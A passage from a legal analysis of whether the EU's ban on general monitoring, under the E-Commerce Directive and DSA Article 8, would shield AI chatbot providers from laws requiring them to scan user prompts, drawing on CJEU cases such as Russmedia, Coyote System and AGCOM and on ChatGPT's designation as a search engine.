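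Poland still lost, because the directive contained enough safeguards. It forbids measures that block lawful uploads, and it guarantees users the right to upload quotations, criticism and parody. Platforms have to act only on works for which rights holders have given them the necessary information. Users can complain about a wrongly blocked upload and take the dispute to an outside body or a court. The directive also requires the Commission to discuss good practice with platforms, rights holders and users' organisations. The *Opinion of Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe* (2021) had recommended the same result, concluding that the legislature may impose filtering duties if it adds enough safeguards.

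The remaining safeguard was a clause stating that Article 17 must not lead to general monitoring. The Court relied on *Glawischnig-Piesczek* to interpret this clause. SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government's action against Article 17 of Copyright* reports that platforms cannot be required to keep out content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. A filter may therefore check every upload before publication and still count as specific monitoring, as long as it looks for works that someone else has identified.

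The judgment changed the earlier rule in two ways. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* a court had identified the content, but under Article 17 a record company can do so. The directive's preamble also requires a person to review users' complaints, which partly answers Keller's worry about uncorrected mistakes. A law can apparently require a provider to reconsider a blocked item after the user objects, without requiring it to assess everything in advance.

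EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that the Court had avoided the central question of whether automated tools can ever screen uploads reasonably. That seems right, because the Court upheld the duty on the condition that filters distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads but did not examine whether any existing filter could.

### Sorting four duties on an AI provider

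The test in these cases is whether the provider can act on information that someone else has identified for it or must assess lawfulness independently. The Court later repeated in *Coyote System* that an order to block identified information is allowed.

The test can also reconcile *Scarlet* with the later cases. SABAM wanted Scarlet to look for works in a catalogue, which sounds specific, but Scarlet would also have had to determine which customers were sharing those works unlawfully. On this view, the filter failed because it required that determination. The Court did not put it this way in 2011, but this reading explains all the results, and a government defending a scanning law would probably adopt it.

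Four possible duties on an AI provider show how the test works. The table assumes, as before, that the ban protects AI providers.

| Duty | Who or what identifies the target | What the provider must decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match uploads against known abuse images | A database of fingerprints | Whether the fingerprints match | Specific, so allowed |
| Block a text that a court has identified | The court's order | Whether the text is the same or essentially unchanged | Specific, so allowed |
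| Detect any request for weapons help | Only a category in the law | Whether each prompt seeks such help | General, so barred |
| Detect any sign of violent intent | Only a category in the law | What each user means and might do | General, so barred |

Matching known abuse images is the easiest duty to defend. Someone has already examined each image and added it to the database. A challenger could still argue that the provider checks every upload, but that argument failed in *Poland*. The result would change if the law also required providers to find new abuse images, because no database could identify those and a classifier would have to judge them. (The EU's rules on scanning private messages for abuse material raise the same distinction.)

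Suppose a court declares a particular bomb-making manual illegal and orders an AI provider to block it. The provider can easily match a prompt to the manual if a user pastes in a page. Matching is harder if the user asks for a summary, or translates a passage and changes a few quantities, and at some point the provider is no longer looking for an essentially unchanged text. A journalist might also paste in the same page to ask what it says. The order would be safest if it covered copies and close paraphrases and let users contest a block.

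A provider required to detect any request for weapons help would have no specified text to search for. It would have to decide whether a question about a toxin comes from a student, a novelist or a poisoner. A legislature could narrow the duty by listing particular items, such as the genetic sequences of named viruses, and requiring providers to block prompts that contain them. This narrower duty would probably pass the Court's test, but it would miss anyone who described what they wanted in ordinary words.

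Violent intent is harder still, because there is nothing to put on a list. The provider would have to infer intent from everything a user had written, which comes close to the active search for signs of illegality that the second half of the ban prohibits. The authorities could instead obtain an order to monitor the account of a particular person already under suspicion. This would resemble the measures against known sellers in *L'Oréal v eBay*, although reading someone's conversations is much more intrusive than suspending their shop.

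Advances in AI give governments a new argument for the two duties in the table that fail. Keller notes that in 2019 no major platform was known to use text filters to block posts automatically, because the same words can be unlawful in one place and innocent in another. A language model can now identify what a whole conversation is about without any employee reading it. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the Court said no independent assessment was necessary because the host could use automated tools, so a government could argue that a sufficiently good classifier removes the need for assessment altogether.

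This reads too much into one word. The Court allowed the search for equivalent posts because an Austrian court had already settled whether the message was illegal, and the software only had to recognise it. With a weapons classifier, the provider would choose the examples and the threshold, so it would still be making the legal judgement itself, on prompts that no court or outside body had examined. In *Poland*, the Court also treated automation as a reason for stronger safeguards (paragraph 67). But it has not yet ruled on a filter that can interpret meaning, so the point remains open.

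### Russmedia and the false advertisement

In December 2025 the Court approved a duty that is hard to reconcile with this test. The case began on August 1, 2018, when an unidentified person posted an ad on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The ad included her telephone number and photographs of her used without her consent. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed it less than an hour after she asked, but other websites had already copied it.

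She sued, and a court in Cluj awarded her damages. A higher court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, protected by the hosting exemption. She then appealed, and the Cluj Court of Appeal asked the CJEU how the exemption relates to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the person or company that determines why and how to process personal data. Two parties can be joint controllers of the same data. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) explains why the Court's Grand Chamber treated Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser as joint controllers. Russmedia's terms allowed it to use, modify, translate and pass on advertisements for its own commercial purposes. It also decided how the site presented and classified them and how long they stayed up, and it let people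 advertise anonymously. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller even though it had no part in the advertiser's malicious aim.

The advertisement also contained sensitive data, a category that includes information about a person's sex life, health, religion and political opinions. Such information counts as sensitive even if it is false. Publishing it normally requires the explicit consent of the person concerned, which the woman had not given.

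The Court therefore imposed three duties that apply before publication, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-492/23*. The operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data. It must check whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear in the advertisement. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that this person has explicitly consented or that another GDPR exception applies. Once an advertisement with sensitive data is online, the operator must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying it unlawfully.

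These duties apply where an operator knows, or ought to know, that users are liable to post sensitive data about others. The Court stressed that publication is dangerous because any internet user can see the advertisement and copies may be impossible to erase.

Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption or the ban on general monitoring to avoid the duties. The Court's main reason was that the E-Commerce Directive does not cover questions of data protection, so neither rule could limit what the GDPR requires. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) also presents this relationship between the two laws as one of the central holdings. In paragraph 132 of the judgment, the Court added without explanation that complying with the GDPR could not "in any event" be classified as general monitoring.

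### What critics and defenders make of it

Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, calls paragraph 132 odd because the Court had just said that the directive's rules did not apply. Keller also thinks the paragraph is wrong under either of the Court's earlier approaches. Publi24 probably has to review every advertisement, which would have been general monitoring under *L'Oréal v eBay*. It also has to decide whether new advertisements are lawful when no court or victim has identified them, which is the independent assessment that *Glawischnig-Piesczek* rules out. Keller expects future claimants to argue that the Court has quietly redefined general monitoring.

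Erik Tuchtfeld makes a related complaint in Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025). In *Poland*, the Court spent 41 paragraphs examining whether a filter the legislature had chosen was compatible with freedom of expression. In *Russmedia*, it derived a filter from general language about "technical and organisational measures" without examining freedom of expression. One explanation may be that the company, according to Keller, did not file a brief, but the Advocate General had raised the tension with other rights.

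Lorna Woods, an emerita professor at the University of Essex, is more sympathetic to the ruling. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025), she argues that it "is not a bolt out of the blue" because the Court had already interpreted "controller" broadly in cases such as *Fashion ID*. She emphasises that the judgment depends on its facts, especially the presence of sensitive data, and that data protection law gives victims a means of redress. The directive's wording also supports the Court's main reason, since it expressly excluded data protection from the directive's scope.

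On monitoring, however, Woods nearly agrees with the critics. Woods observes that the Court did not explain paragraph 132, and that a site may have to scan all its content to find the sensitive data. Checking images against a database of known abuse material might be specific monitoring, but Woods describes the new duty as "more open ended". Woods and the critics disagree mainly about how far the judgment will reach.

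Paragraph 132 may be open to a narrower reading. The Court said that the measures must suit the context and risks of each service, so perhaps a site could ask advertisers to declare sensitive data, or check only the sections where abuse is likely. Publi24 has a "Matrimonial" section that appears to include advertisements for sex work, and stricter checks there would be much more targeted than searching every advertisement on the site. But Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, points out that the Court never mentioned this section. It reasoned as though running an ordinary advertising site was enough. Woods also leaves open whether a site could carry out the checks without scanning content.

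Another way to limit the judgment is to confine it to the old directive. Article 8 of the DSA, unlike Article 15 of the directive, is not addressed only to member states, so it arguably also prevents the Court from deriving a general monitoring duty from an EU regulation such as the GDPR. The DSA also replaces the directive's exclusion of data protection with a statement that it applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* considers it unlikely that the Court would give much weight to the new wording. Keller hopes such arguments will succeed but finds none of them entirely convincing on its own.

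### Prompts about other people

People often give chatbots sensitive data about others, such as a partner's depression, a colleague's pregnancy or a neighbour's politics, usually without that person's consent. An AI provider that uses conversations to improve its models also processes this data for its own purposes, which was one reason Russmedia counted as a controller. Someone could therefore argue that the provider must screen prompts for sensitive data and refuse those about third parties.

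The argument is weak for an ordinary private conversation. The duties in *Russmedia* apply before publication, and the Court justified them by the risk that anyone on the internet could see and copy the data. A user who asks how to support a depressed partner publishes nothing, so screening the prompt would not avert that risk. It would also require the provider to analyse the user's own sensitive data. The GDPR still governs what the provider does with the information, but that is not a duty to search every conversation for it.

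The argument is much stronger where a chatbot's output goes straight to the public, as when a social network's built-in model posts the images it creates. A user might upload a photograph of a classmate and ask for a sexual image. Woods suggests that *Russmedia* could apply to intimate images shared without consent. The operator of such a service could hardly claim it had no reason to expect them. The operator might have to check the request or the finished image before posting it, even though nobody had identified that image in advance.

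A government could also try to use *Russmedia* to defend the full scanning law. If the duty to scan protected personal data, the government could use the Court's main reason to argue that the ban on general monitoring does not prevent it. That reason would not cover a duty to look for requests for weapons help or for planned attacks, because such a duty has a different purpose and would not come from the GDPR. The government could then rely only on paragraph 132 of the judgment, and would have to supply the explanation that the Court omitted.

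## Does the ban protect a chatbot provider at all?

The distinction between general and specific monitoring matters to an AI provider only if the ban covers that provider. Article 8 of the DSA protects "providers of intermediary services", and Article 3(g) recognises three such services: mere conduit, caching and hosting. A chatbot provider is not much like a mere conduit, because the user addresses the prompt to the provider's own model and the prompt usually goes no further. Nor does a chatbot provider cache information in the DSA's sense, which means storing it so that it can be passed on faster. Some AI providers sell "prompt caching", but this only avoids processing the same text twice.

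That leaves hosting, "the storage of information provided by, and at the request of ...". A recipient is anyone who uses the service, so a provider is a host only if it stores information that a user supplied and asked it to store.

A product can meet this definition in part. Under recital 15 of the DSA, a company that offers several services has to follow the regulation only for the services it covers. Recital 29 adds that classification depends on what a service technically does and is decided case by case. So it makes sense to consider the contents of a chatbot account one at a time.

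### What a chatbot stores, and at whose request

Storing uploaded files fits the definition of hosting best. A user who keeps a folder of contracts in a chatbot to ask questions about them later is using it as a cloud drive, a standard example of a host. The user still supplied the contracts, even though a model then processes them.

Custom assistants fit almost as well. Since November 2023, ChatGPT users have been able to build "custom GPTs" by writing instructions and attaching files, and to share them with other people. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) treats this feature as the part of ChatGPT that most resembles an online platform, the DSA's term for a host that also spreads its users' information to the public. If a teacher publishes an assistant that coaches pupils in chemistry, OpenAI hosts the teacher's instructions much as YouTube hosts a video. But the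 pupils' questions are ordinary prompts and the replies are ordinary answers, so the assistant's status doesn't determine the status of either.

A saved chat mixes the user's text with the chatbot's. The user's part resembles the diaries that Netlog's members kept on its servers, since the user expects to find the text again and can delete it. Deleting the chat ends the user's request for storage. If Anthropic's systems have flagged the chat and Anthropic keeps a copy for up to two years, it is storing that copy for its own purposes and, on the wording of the definition, no longer hosts it.

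Prompts that the provider doesn't save are a harder case. The servers hold a prompt for the seconds it takes to answer it, but the user asked for an answer, not for storage. Lorente and Gardhouse argue, in the context of search queries, that users implicitly request storage when a service could not work as they expect without it. This argument is more persuasive for a chatbot than for a search engine, because a chatbot can't follow an instruction such as "make it shorter" unless the provider has kept the previous message.

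The argument is too broad. An online shop can't deliver a parcel without storing the customer's address, yet few people would call the shop a host. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the storage is useful to the customer in itself. A saved chat would pass that test, while a prompt deleted after the answer would probably fail. Business customers that negotiated zero data retention to protect their privacy would then have the weakest claim to the ban's protection.

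Generated answers fit the DSA's liability exemptions worst, because the model composes them and no user provides them. Under Recital 18, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider itself. *German Courts Reshape Data Protection Landscape* (2026) reports that a Munich court took a similar view of a related product in May 2026, when it held Google responsible for false statements in its AI-generated search answers.

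Some answers are borderline cases. If a user pastes in a letter and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, nearly every word of the answer comes from the user. If the user then saves that answer in a document and uploads it again, it clearly becomes the user's information. But in most answers the provider's model produces both the substance and the wording, so it would be hard to say that the provider is storing what someone else supplied.

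### One service or several?

Much of the academic disagreement arises because scholars look at different parts of the product. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that such models fall outside the DSA because users request information from them rather than supply it. Barata also finds that chatbots fit none of the three categories. Bassini and Palumbo agree that the fit is poor but still consider the DSA's framework useful.

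Hacker and his co-authors are right about the answers a chatbot generates, but their argument is weaker for what users type and upload. ChatGPT has also changed since they wrote, adding custom assistants in November 2023 and a fully developed search feature in October 2024.

Also in 2023, Botero Arcila compared ChatGPT to a search engine. This raises a difficulty because the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, "in principle, all websites", but does not assign it to any of the three kinds. Lorente and Gardhouse quote Botero Arcila's view that search engines "don't fit squarely" in any of them. Botero Arcila still thought search engines could count as hosts in a broad sense, and noted that ChatGPT stores its users' queries on its servers, much as Google's advertising service AdWords stores information for advertisers.

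Lorente and Gardhouse build on this by describing ChatGPT as a hybrid of two kinds of host, a search engine and an online platform. They argue that search engines are hosts because the DSA often groups them with online platforms, which are hosts by definition. They also rely on the legislative history. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to list search engines separately and give them the liability rules for caching, but the final text did not adopt this. That counts against treating search engines as caches, but it doesn't establish that they are hosts, because the legislators may have left the question for the courts.

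Lorente and Gardhouse's case for including chat without web search is even weaker, because the definition requires searches of websites and a model that answers from its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, doesn't search any. They think it "overly formalist" to exclude such a service just because it doesn't look anything up. Training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the parameters, and users ask the model open-ended questions as they would a search engine. They also cite recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which accepts that a chatbot can be used to provide a search engine. But the chatbot in that recital performs web searches, so the recital supports their case only where ChatGPT does too.

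These positions differ on whether to classify the product as a whole or function by function. Recital 15 favours classifying by function, which also makes sense because the same company may store a user's photographs, search the web and write a poem within one conversation.

### The designation of ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026), up from 120.4 million for the six months to September 30, 2025 (Lorente and Gardhouse). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which concern the risks that very large services pose to society (European Commission, *Commission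 Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Commission describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". It says ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web", which implies that some responses involve no search, but it doesn't say whether those responses are part of the designated service. The Commission's position has changed since October 2025, when it indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of another designated service, as Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported.

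Commentators differ on which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, it covers retrieval but not most conversation. On this reading, a request for the names of candidates in a local election would fall under the DSA, while a discussion of whom to vote for might not. The article appeared before the Commission had published its full decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on its social networking and not on its messaging. They also suggest that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, even if the Commission never designates it separately.

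The user figures support the narrower reading because they count only people who use search, while the description of the service as a hybrid supports the wider one. Neither settles much about monitoring, since a provider can have a duty to assess a system's risks even if that system is not an intermediary service.

The choice of label also mattered for liability. The Commission could have designated ChatGPT as a very large online *platform*, but platforms are hosts. The Next Web points out that this designation would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content, for which OpenAI isn't responsible. The article cites João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, who sees a third function in ChatGPT besides search and platform, closer to publishing its own material. No category in the DSA covers that function.

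### Does designation bring the ban with it?

OpenAI has a simple argument that the ban protects it. Article 8 protects providers of intermediary services, a search engine is by definition an intermediary service, and the Commission has found that ChatGPT is a search engine. OpenAI could add that this protection does not depend on size. The ban is not one of the DSA's extra rules for very large services, and according to the Commission, ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general obligations for search engines before the designation. So a small company whose chatbot searches the web could use the same argument.

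The designation is therefore evidence that the ban applies, but the protection comes from Article 8. A court ruling on a scanning law's validity would have to interpret that article, and it might disagree with the Commission about what kind of service ChatGPT is. It might also hold that a search engine is an intermediary only if it fits one of the three kinds of service in Article 3(g)'s general definition. But the Act defines search engines as intermediaries, and that reading could exclude them, which is a good reason to expect a court to treat them as intermediaries.

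Under Recital 15, the ban on general monitoring protects a company's intermediary services but not its other activities. If a bank runs a customer forum, for example, the ban covers the forum but not the banking. Read literally, the ban would stop authorities from ordering a company that provides any intermediary service to monitor anything it transmits or stores, which would wrongly free the bank from its duty to watch transactions for money laundering. Because of this limit, designating ChatGPT as a search engine helps OpenAI with searches, but OpenAI needs a separate argument, based on hosting, for the rest of the conversation.

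### A navigation app and the meaning of control

Whether OpenAI can make that separate argument depends on what disqualifies a host. The Court's most important ruling on this is *Coyote System* (2026), which concerned a driving assistance service that relays its users' warnings about roadside checks. French law allows the authorities to suppress such warnings. As *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025) explains, the operator must hide all the messages it would normally show on the listed roads, for up to two hours for an alcohol or drug check and up to 12 hours for other checks, such as a search for a wanted person. The restriction can cover roads up to ten kilometres from the check in open country and up to two kilometres in a built-up area.

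Coyote objected that France was imposing a monitoring duty on a neutral host, meaning one that neither knows nor controls its users' information. The French Council of State asked the Court whether Coyote was a host at all.

Szpunar advised that it was not. According to the CJEU's summary of the Opinion, he reasoned that the service's algorithm transformed users' data into "a new information layer" rather than merely storing and spreading it as provided. This reasoning would be very damaging to AI providers, because a government could apply it almost unchanged to chatbots, whose purpose is to turn what users type into new text.

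The Grand Chamber took a different approach in a judgment of June 16, 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest June 2026* (2026), either knowledge of the information or control over it is enough for a provider to lose the hosting exemption. A provider that controls the information loses the exemption even if its service is automated and it never becomes aware of what users have written. It can exercise that control through an algorithm it set up in advance, without intervening in any particular message.

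According to the Court, a provider does not gain control over information merely by using an algorithm to categorise and index it. The provider has control if the algorithm also determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" information is or is not broadcast. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* adds that the algorithm must do this in the interest of the provider or its service. The French court must decide whether Coyote's algorithm does so.

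Lawyers disagree about how many services this affects. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* warns that a platform that uses any automatic recommender or moderation system may now lose the exemption. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* reads the judgment more narrowly, because the Court cited its earlier ruling in *YouTube and Cyando*. Under that ruling, a platform can recommend videos based on users' preferences and remain a host. In EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), Christoph Schmon objects that control has never had such a broad meaning, and that relaying traffic alerts is very different from running a social network's feed.

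Matheson's reading is easier to reconcile with the cases, but "order of priority" describes almost any feed, so platforms have reason to worry. Chatbot providers have less to worry about, at least with prompts. Coyote's algorithm determined what *other drivers* would see, whereas an ordinary prompt stays between the user and the provider. A list of old chats sorted by date is only an index. Some chatbots also retrieve details from earlier conversations to answer new questions. This is a more active use of stored text, but the details still go back only to the person who supplied them.

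The Court's formula fits fairly well where a provider does spread users' material, for example if OpenAI's algorithm ranks the custom assistants it shows to the public, or if a social network publishes the images its users generate. If anyone controls a model's answers, the AI provider does. But under the Court's approach, unlike Szpunar's, a provider could control everything the model writes and still be a neutral host of the user's stored prompts.

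### Can a provider know too much?

A month later the Court applied the other ground, knowledge, in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*. Italy bans almost all gambling advertising, and its communications regulator, AGCOM, had fined Google €750,000 over five YouTube channels that promoted gambling sites and ordered it to remove 630 videos. According to the judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), the problem arose from Google's partner programme, under which it shared advertising revenue with the channels' creator. Before admitting a creator, Google examined the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions, but it did not watch every video.

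The Court held on July 16, 2026 that this examination gave Google knowledge of the channel's essential content, so Google could not rely on the hosting exemption for the channel, as Matheson explains. The CJEU's press release also repeats the point from *Coyote System* that a provider which has fixed the terms of distribution by algorithm can't use automation as an excuse.

This looks like a problem for AI providers, which examine far more than Google did. OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers over their users' prompts, and their staff read some of the flagged conversations. A government could argue that the companies know what their users write because they scan voluntarily, so they are no longer neutral and the ban no longer protects them from an order to scan everything.

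Article 7 of the DSA rules out most of this argument. A provider does not lose the liability exemptions solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith and with due care, or because it takes measures to comply with the law. Without the protection for legally required measures, a state could order a host to scan and then use the resulting knowledge to show that the host had no right to object. The E-Commerce Directive, which the Court was interpreting in *AGCOM*, had no equivalent provision.

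Article 7 has two gaps, however. It protects searches for illegal content, but much of what AI providers look for, such as questions about pathogens, is lawful. It also preserves the liability exemptions without mentioning the monitoring ban. A court that made the ban depend on neutrality would therefore have to extend Article 7 to cover the ban.

Even apart from Article 7, the comparison with Google is imperfect, because Google had examined the channel whose videos were in dispute as part of a decision to go into business with its creator. A reviewer who reads one flagged conversation learns nothing about the millions that nobody opens. The classifier does process those, but the Court in *Coyote System* accepted that a provider may remain unaware of information because it handles it automatically. Governments may reply that a modern classifier can interpret a conversation, which Coyote's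 software had no need to do. The Court has not yet had to decide whether such interpretation counts as knowledge on the provider's part.

### Does a provider that loses its neutrality also lose the ban?

Matheson concludes that if a court finds knowledge or control, the provider loses both the hosting exemption and the protection of the ban on general monitoring, because the ban "is not a free-standing protection available to every online platform". Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* reports the same consequence. If they are right, the Charter would be almost the only legal barrier to imposing the full scanning law on an AI provider.

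They are right about the old directive. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest, a service whose provider controls the information does not "consist of" storing what users provide, so it isn't hosting within the meaning of Article 14, and Article 15(1) "is not applicable either". The second conclusion follows from the text of Article 15(1), which protected providers only "when providing the services covered by Articles 12, 13 and 14". A service that falls outside Article 14, and was never a conduit or a cache, therefore falls outside Article 15 too.

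Coyote would have lost this part of its case even without the Court's remark about Article 15. The Court went on to hold that France could suppress the warnings even if Coyote *was* a host, because the operator could hide the messages on the listed roads automatically, without learning what they contained. That is a very simple kind of specific monitoring. An AI provider's lawyers would no doubt call the remark about Article 15 unnecessary, but national courts would still be likely to follow it in any dispute that the directive governs, because it comes from the Grand Chamber.

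But a new scanning law would be tested against Article 8 of the DSA, which omits the words on which the Court's second step depended. Article 8 protects "providers of intermediary services" and does not refer to the articles that contain the exemptions. Article 3 defines intermediary services, and Articles 4 to 6 set the conditions for exemption from liability for users' content. A company could therefore meet the definition without qualifying for an exemption.

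Recital 18 of the DSA supports the same conclusion. It denies the *exemptions from liability* to a provider whose active role gives it knowledge or control, but it still calls that company a provider of intermediary services and doesn't mention the monitoring ban.

The DSA's rules on recommender systems supply a further, and perhaps better, argument. Article 3(s) defines these as systems that online platforms use to suggest or prioritise information, including by determining its order, and Article 27 requires platforms to explain how they work. An online platform is a type of host. If a service stopped being a host once its algorithm ranked information, it would also stop being an online platform, and Article 27 would apply to hardly anyone. The largest social networks would escape most of the regulation that the EU wrote with them in mind. So either the Court uses "control" to mean something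 much narrower than ordinary ranking, or a service with control can still be a host under the DSA. Both readings help an AI provider.

The law firms also have arguments for continuity. The DSA's definition of hosting repeats, almost word for word, the phrase the Court interpreted in *Coyote System*. Under Article 89 of the DSA, references in other laws to the old Article 15 now count as references to Article 8, which suggests that the legislature meant to move the ban without changing it. Linklaters sees no obvious reason why the DSA would lead to a different result. Matheson is more cautious and says it is possible that the Court will apply the same interpretation to the DSA.

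On balance, the text favours the provider. A company that stores its users' information but also exercises control over it probably loses the exemption but keeps the protection of Article 8. That would also make sense for users, whose interest in not having all their messages searched does not depend on how the company ranks them. However, the Court has not ruled on the point, and a national government that wanted a scanning law could credibly defend the opposite view. This reading of Article 8 also does not protect a provider's functions that never met the definition of an intermediary service.

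### What the ban might cover

Depending on how the Court resolves these questions, the ban could protect all of a chatbot, none of it, or one of two parts.

| What the ban covers | What the Court would have to accept | What a legislature could still order |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Saved chats make the provider a host, and Article 8 extends to everything stored in them | Specific monitoring only |
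| Stored prompts only, including uploads | Storing users' text is hosting; generating answers is not | Scanning of all answers, and perhaps of prompts that the provider does not save |
| The search function only | Web search is an intermediary service; chat is not, even when saved | Scanning of chats that involve no web search |
| Nothing | A chatbot turns users' information into the provider's own, so it is not an intermediary | General scanning, within the limits of the Charter |

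It seems most likely that the ban covers stored prompts. This reading follows the definition of hosting closely, respects recital 15, and is consistent with *Coyote System* as long as the provider doesn't broadcast the prompts. A government might try to avoid the ban by requiring the provider to screen each prompt before saving it. This would probably fail, because the provider would be examining the same information that it is about to store, and the Court has never let the outcome depend on when the filter runs. The government would have a much better case for customers with zero retention, because the provider never saves their prompts.

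Excluding answers from the ban would leave a larger gap, because an answer usually reveals the question. A reply that explains how to tell an employer about a bipolar diagnosis reveals most of what the user wrote, and a legislature that could order providers to scan every answer would have little need to scan prompts. A court might treat an order to scan answers as an order to scan prompts, since in *Netlog* the judges asked what the provider would in practice have to observe. It could also hold that the ban covers the answers themselves. The definition of hosting requires that the user supplied the information, but Article 8 covers whatever a protected provider transmits or stores, and does not specify who wrote it. Once saved chats have brought the provider within the article, the answers saved alongside the prompts are arguably covered too. The usual objection is that answers are not user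 content, but that makes the argument look weaker than it is.

If the ban covered only search, it would be hard to apply. ChatGPT determines when to search the web, and does so for at least 46 percent of prompts, according to a figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. Nobody knows when a prompt arrives whether it will lead to a search. A law that required screening before the model processes the prompt, as the full scanning law does, would therefore also screen search queries, and would breach the ban to that extent. To avoid this, the legislature would have to let the model decide first and require screening only for prompts that led to no search. A request for instructions on making nerve gas would then go unscanned if the model searched the web to answer it.

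To find that the ban covers no part of ChatGPT, the Court would have to adopt something like Szpunar's view and apply it to the whole product, including the storage of files that the model never changes. It would also have to reconcile that finding with ChatGPT's designation as a search engine, because only an intermediary service can be a search engine under the DSA. If EU institutions want to regulate ChatGPT under the DSA and also order it to scan, they can hardly treat it as an intermediary service when imposing the regulation's duties and then deny that it is one when OpenAI invokes Article 8.

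No such inconsistency would help a small company that offers an open model to other businesses, saves no prompts and has no web search. The ban is least likely to protect this kind of provider, because it stores nothing at its users' request and searches no websites.

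## How do chatbots differ from the services in those cases?

Even if the ban covers a chatbot's stored prompts, a government could argue that the Court's reasoning fits them poorly. The companies in *Scarlet*, *Netlog* and the later cases carried, stored or displayed what people sent to one another, whereas a chatbot provider answers a user's question, usually for that user alone. The government's strongest point would be that the provider produces the answers itself, but that supports a duty to make models safer and gives little support to a duty to search prompts.

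### Processing a prompt and inspecting it

A model has to process all of a prompt to answer it, as the user has asked it to do, whereas Scarlet could deliver a song without examining it. On this view, the ban has no unexamined message to protect, and a user has no further reason to object to a classifier that runs over the same text on the same servers.

But users object to the consequences of the check. Someone who hands a letter to a translator expects the translator to read it, but not to call the police if one paragraph sounds suspicious. Screening produces a verdict on the person who wrote the prompt, which answering the prompt doesn't require. That verdict may outlast the conversation. Anthropic, for example, keeps classifier scores for seven years. Feng draws a similar line for German liability law in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, arguing that software may sort content,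 but only a human assessment that a specific output is unlawful should count as knowledge.

*Netlog* also weakens the government's argument. The social network's servers had to process every photograph and video to show it on a member's profile, yet the Court treated searching the same files for SABAM's works as active observation.

A good model already assesses its users to some extent, because it has to work out what they want in order to help and recognise dangerous requests in order to refuse them. There is therefore no clear technical line between understanding a prompt and judging it. But a refusal stays inside the conversation, whereas the full scanning law would make the provider report the user. The users have the stronger argument here. The government's only remaining point is that scanning would add little cost, since the provider already has readable text and the computers to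 analyse it.

### When the provider supplies the help

In the platform cases, users supplied the harmful material, whether songs, insults or a false advertisement. A chatbot user may type one sentence and receive a page of instructions that the model wrote.

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich, complaining that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine German songs word for word. OpenAI argued that users are responsible for such answers because ChatGPT produces nothing without a prompt. The court disagreed in November 2025, stating that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025), though OpenAI could still appeal. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the ruling was limited to simple prompts, which did not shift liability to the user. Someone who uses an elaborate prompt to get forbidden text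 from a model might bear more of the responsibility.

The first generative AI case to reach the CJEU, *Like Company v Google Ireland*, raises the same issue. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise a Hungarian article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and added that critics feared for the dolphins. Neither the article nor the user had mentioned these details, so it would be odd to call them user content.

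Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion in the case on November 3, 2026. He would hold a chatbot provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judges have not yet ruled. Liability for copied articles also does not determine who is responsible for bomb-making advice, and Szpunar cautions that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's implications (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

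Feng argues that the AI system, rather than the provider, produces the harmful output, so the provider should be liable only for neglecting a duty of care. That duty would normally arise once someone has notified the provider of a specific infringement. Feng criticises a court in Kiel for holding a portal liable for false business information that its software had compiled, whether or not the operator knew of the error. Feng warns that such liability would force providers to monitor every output.

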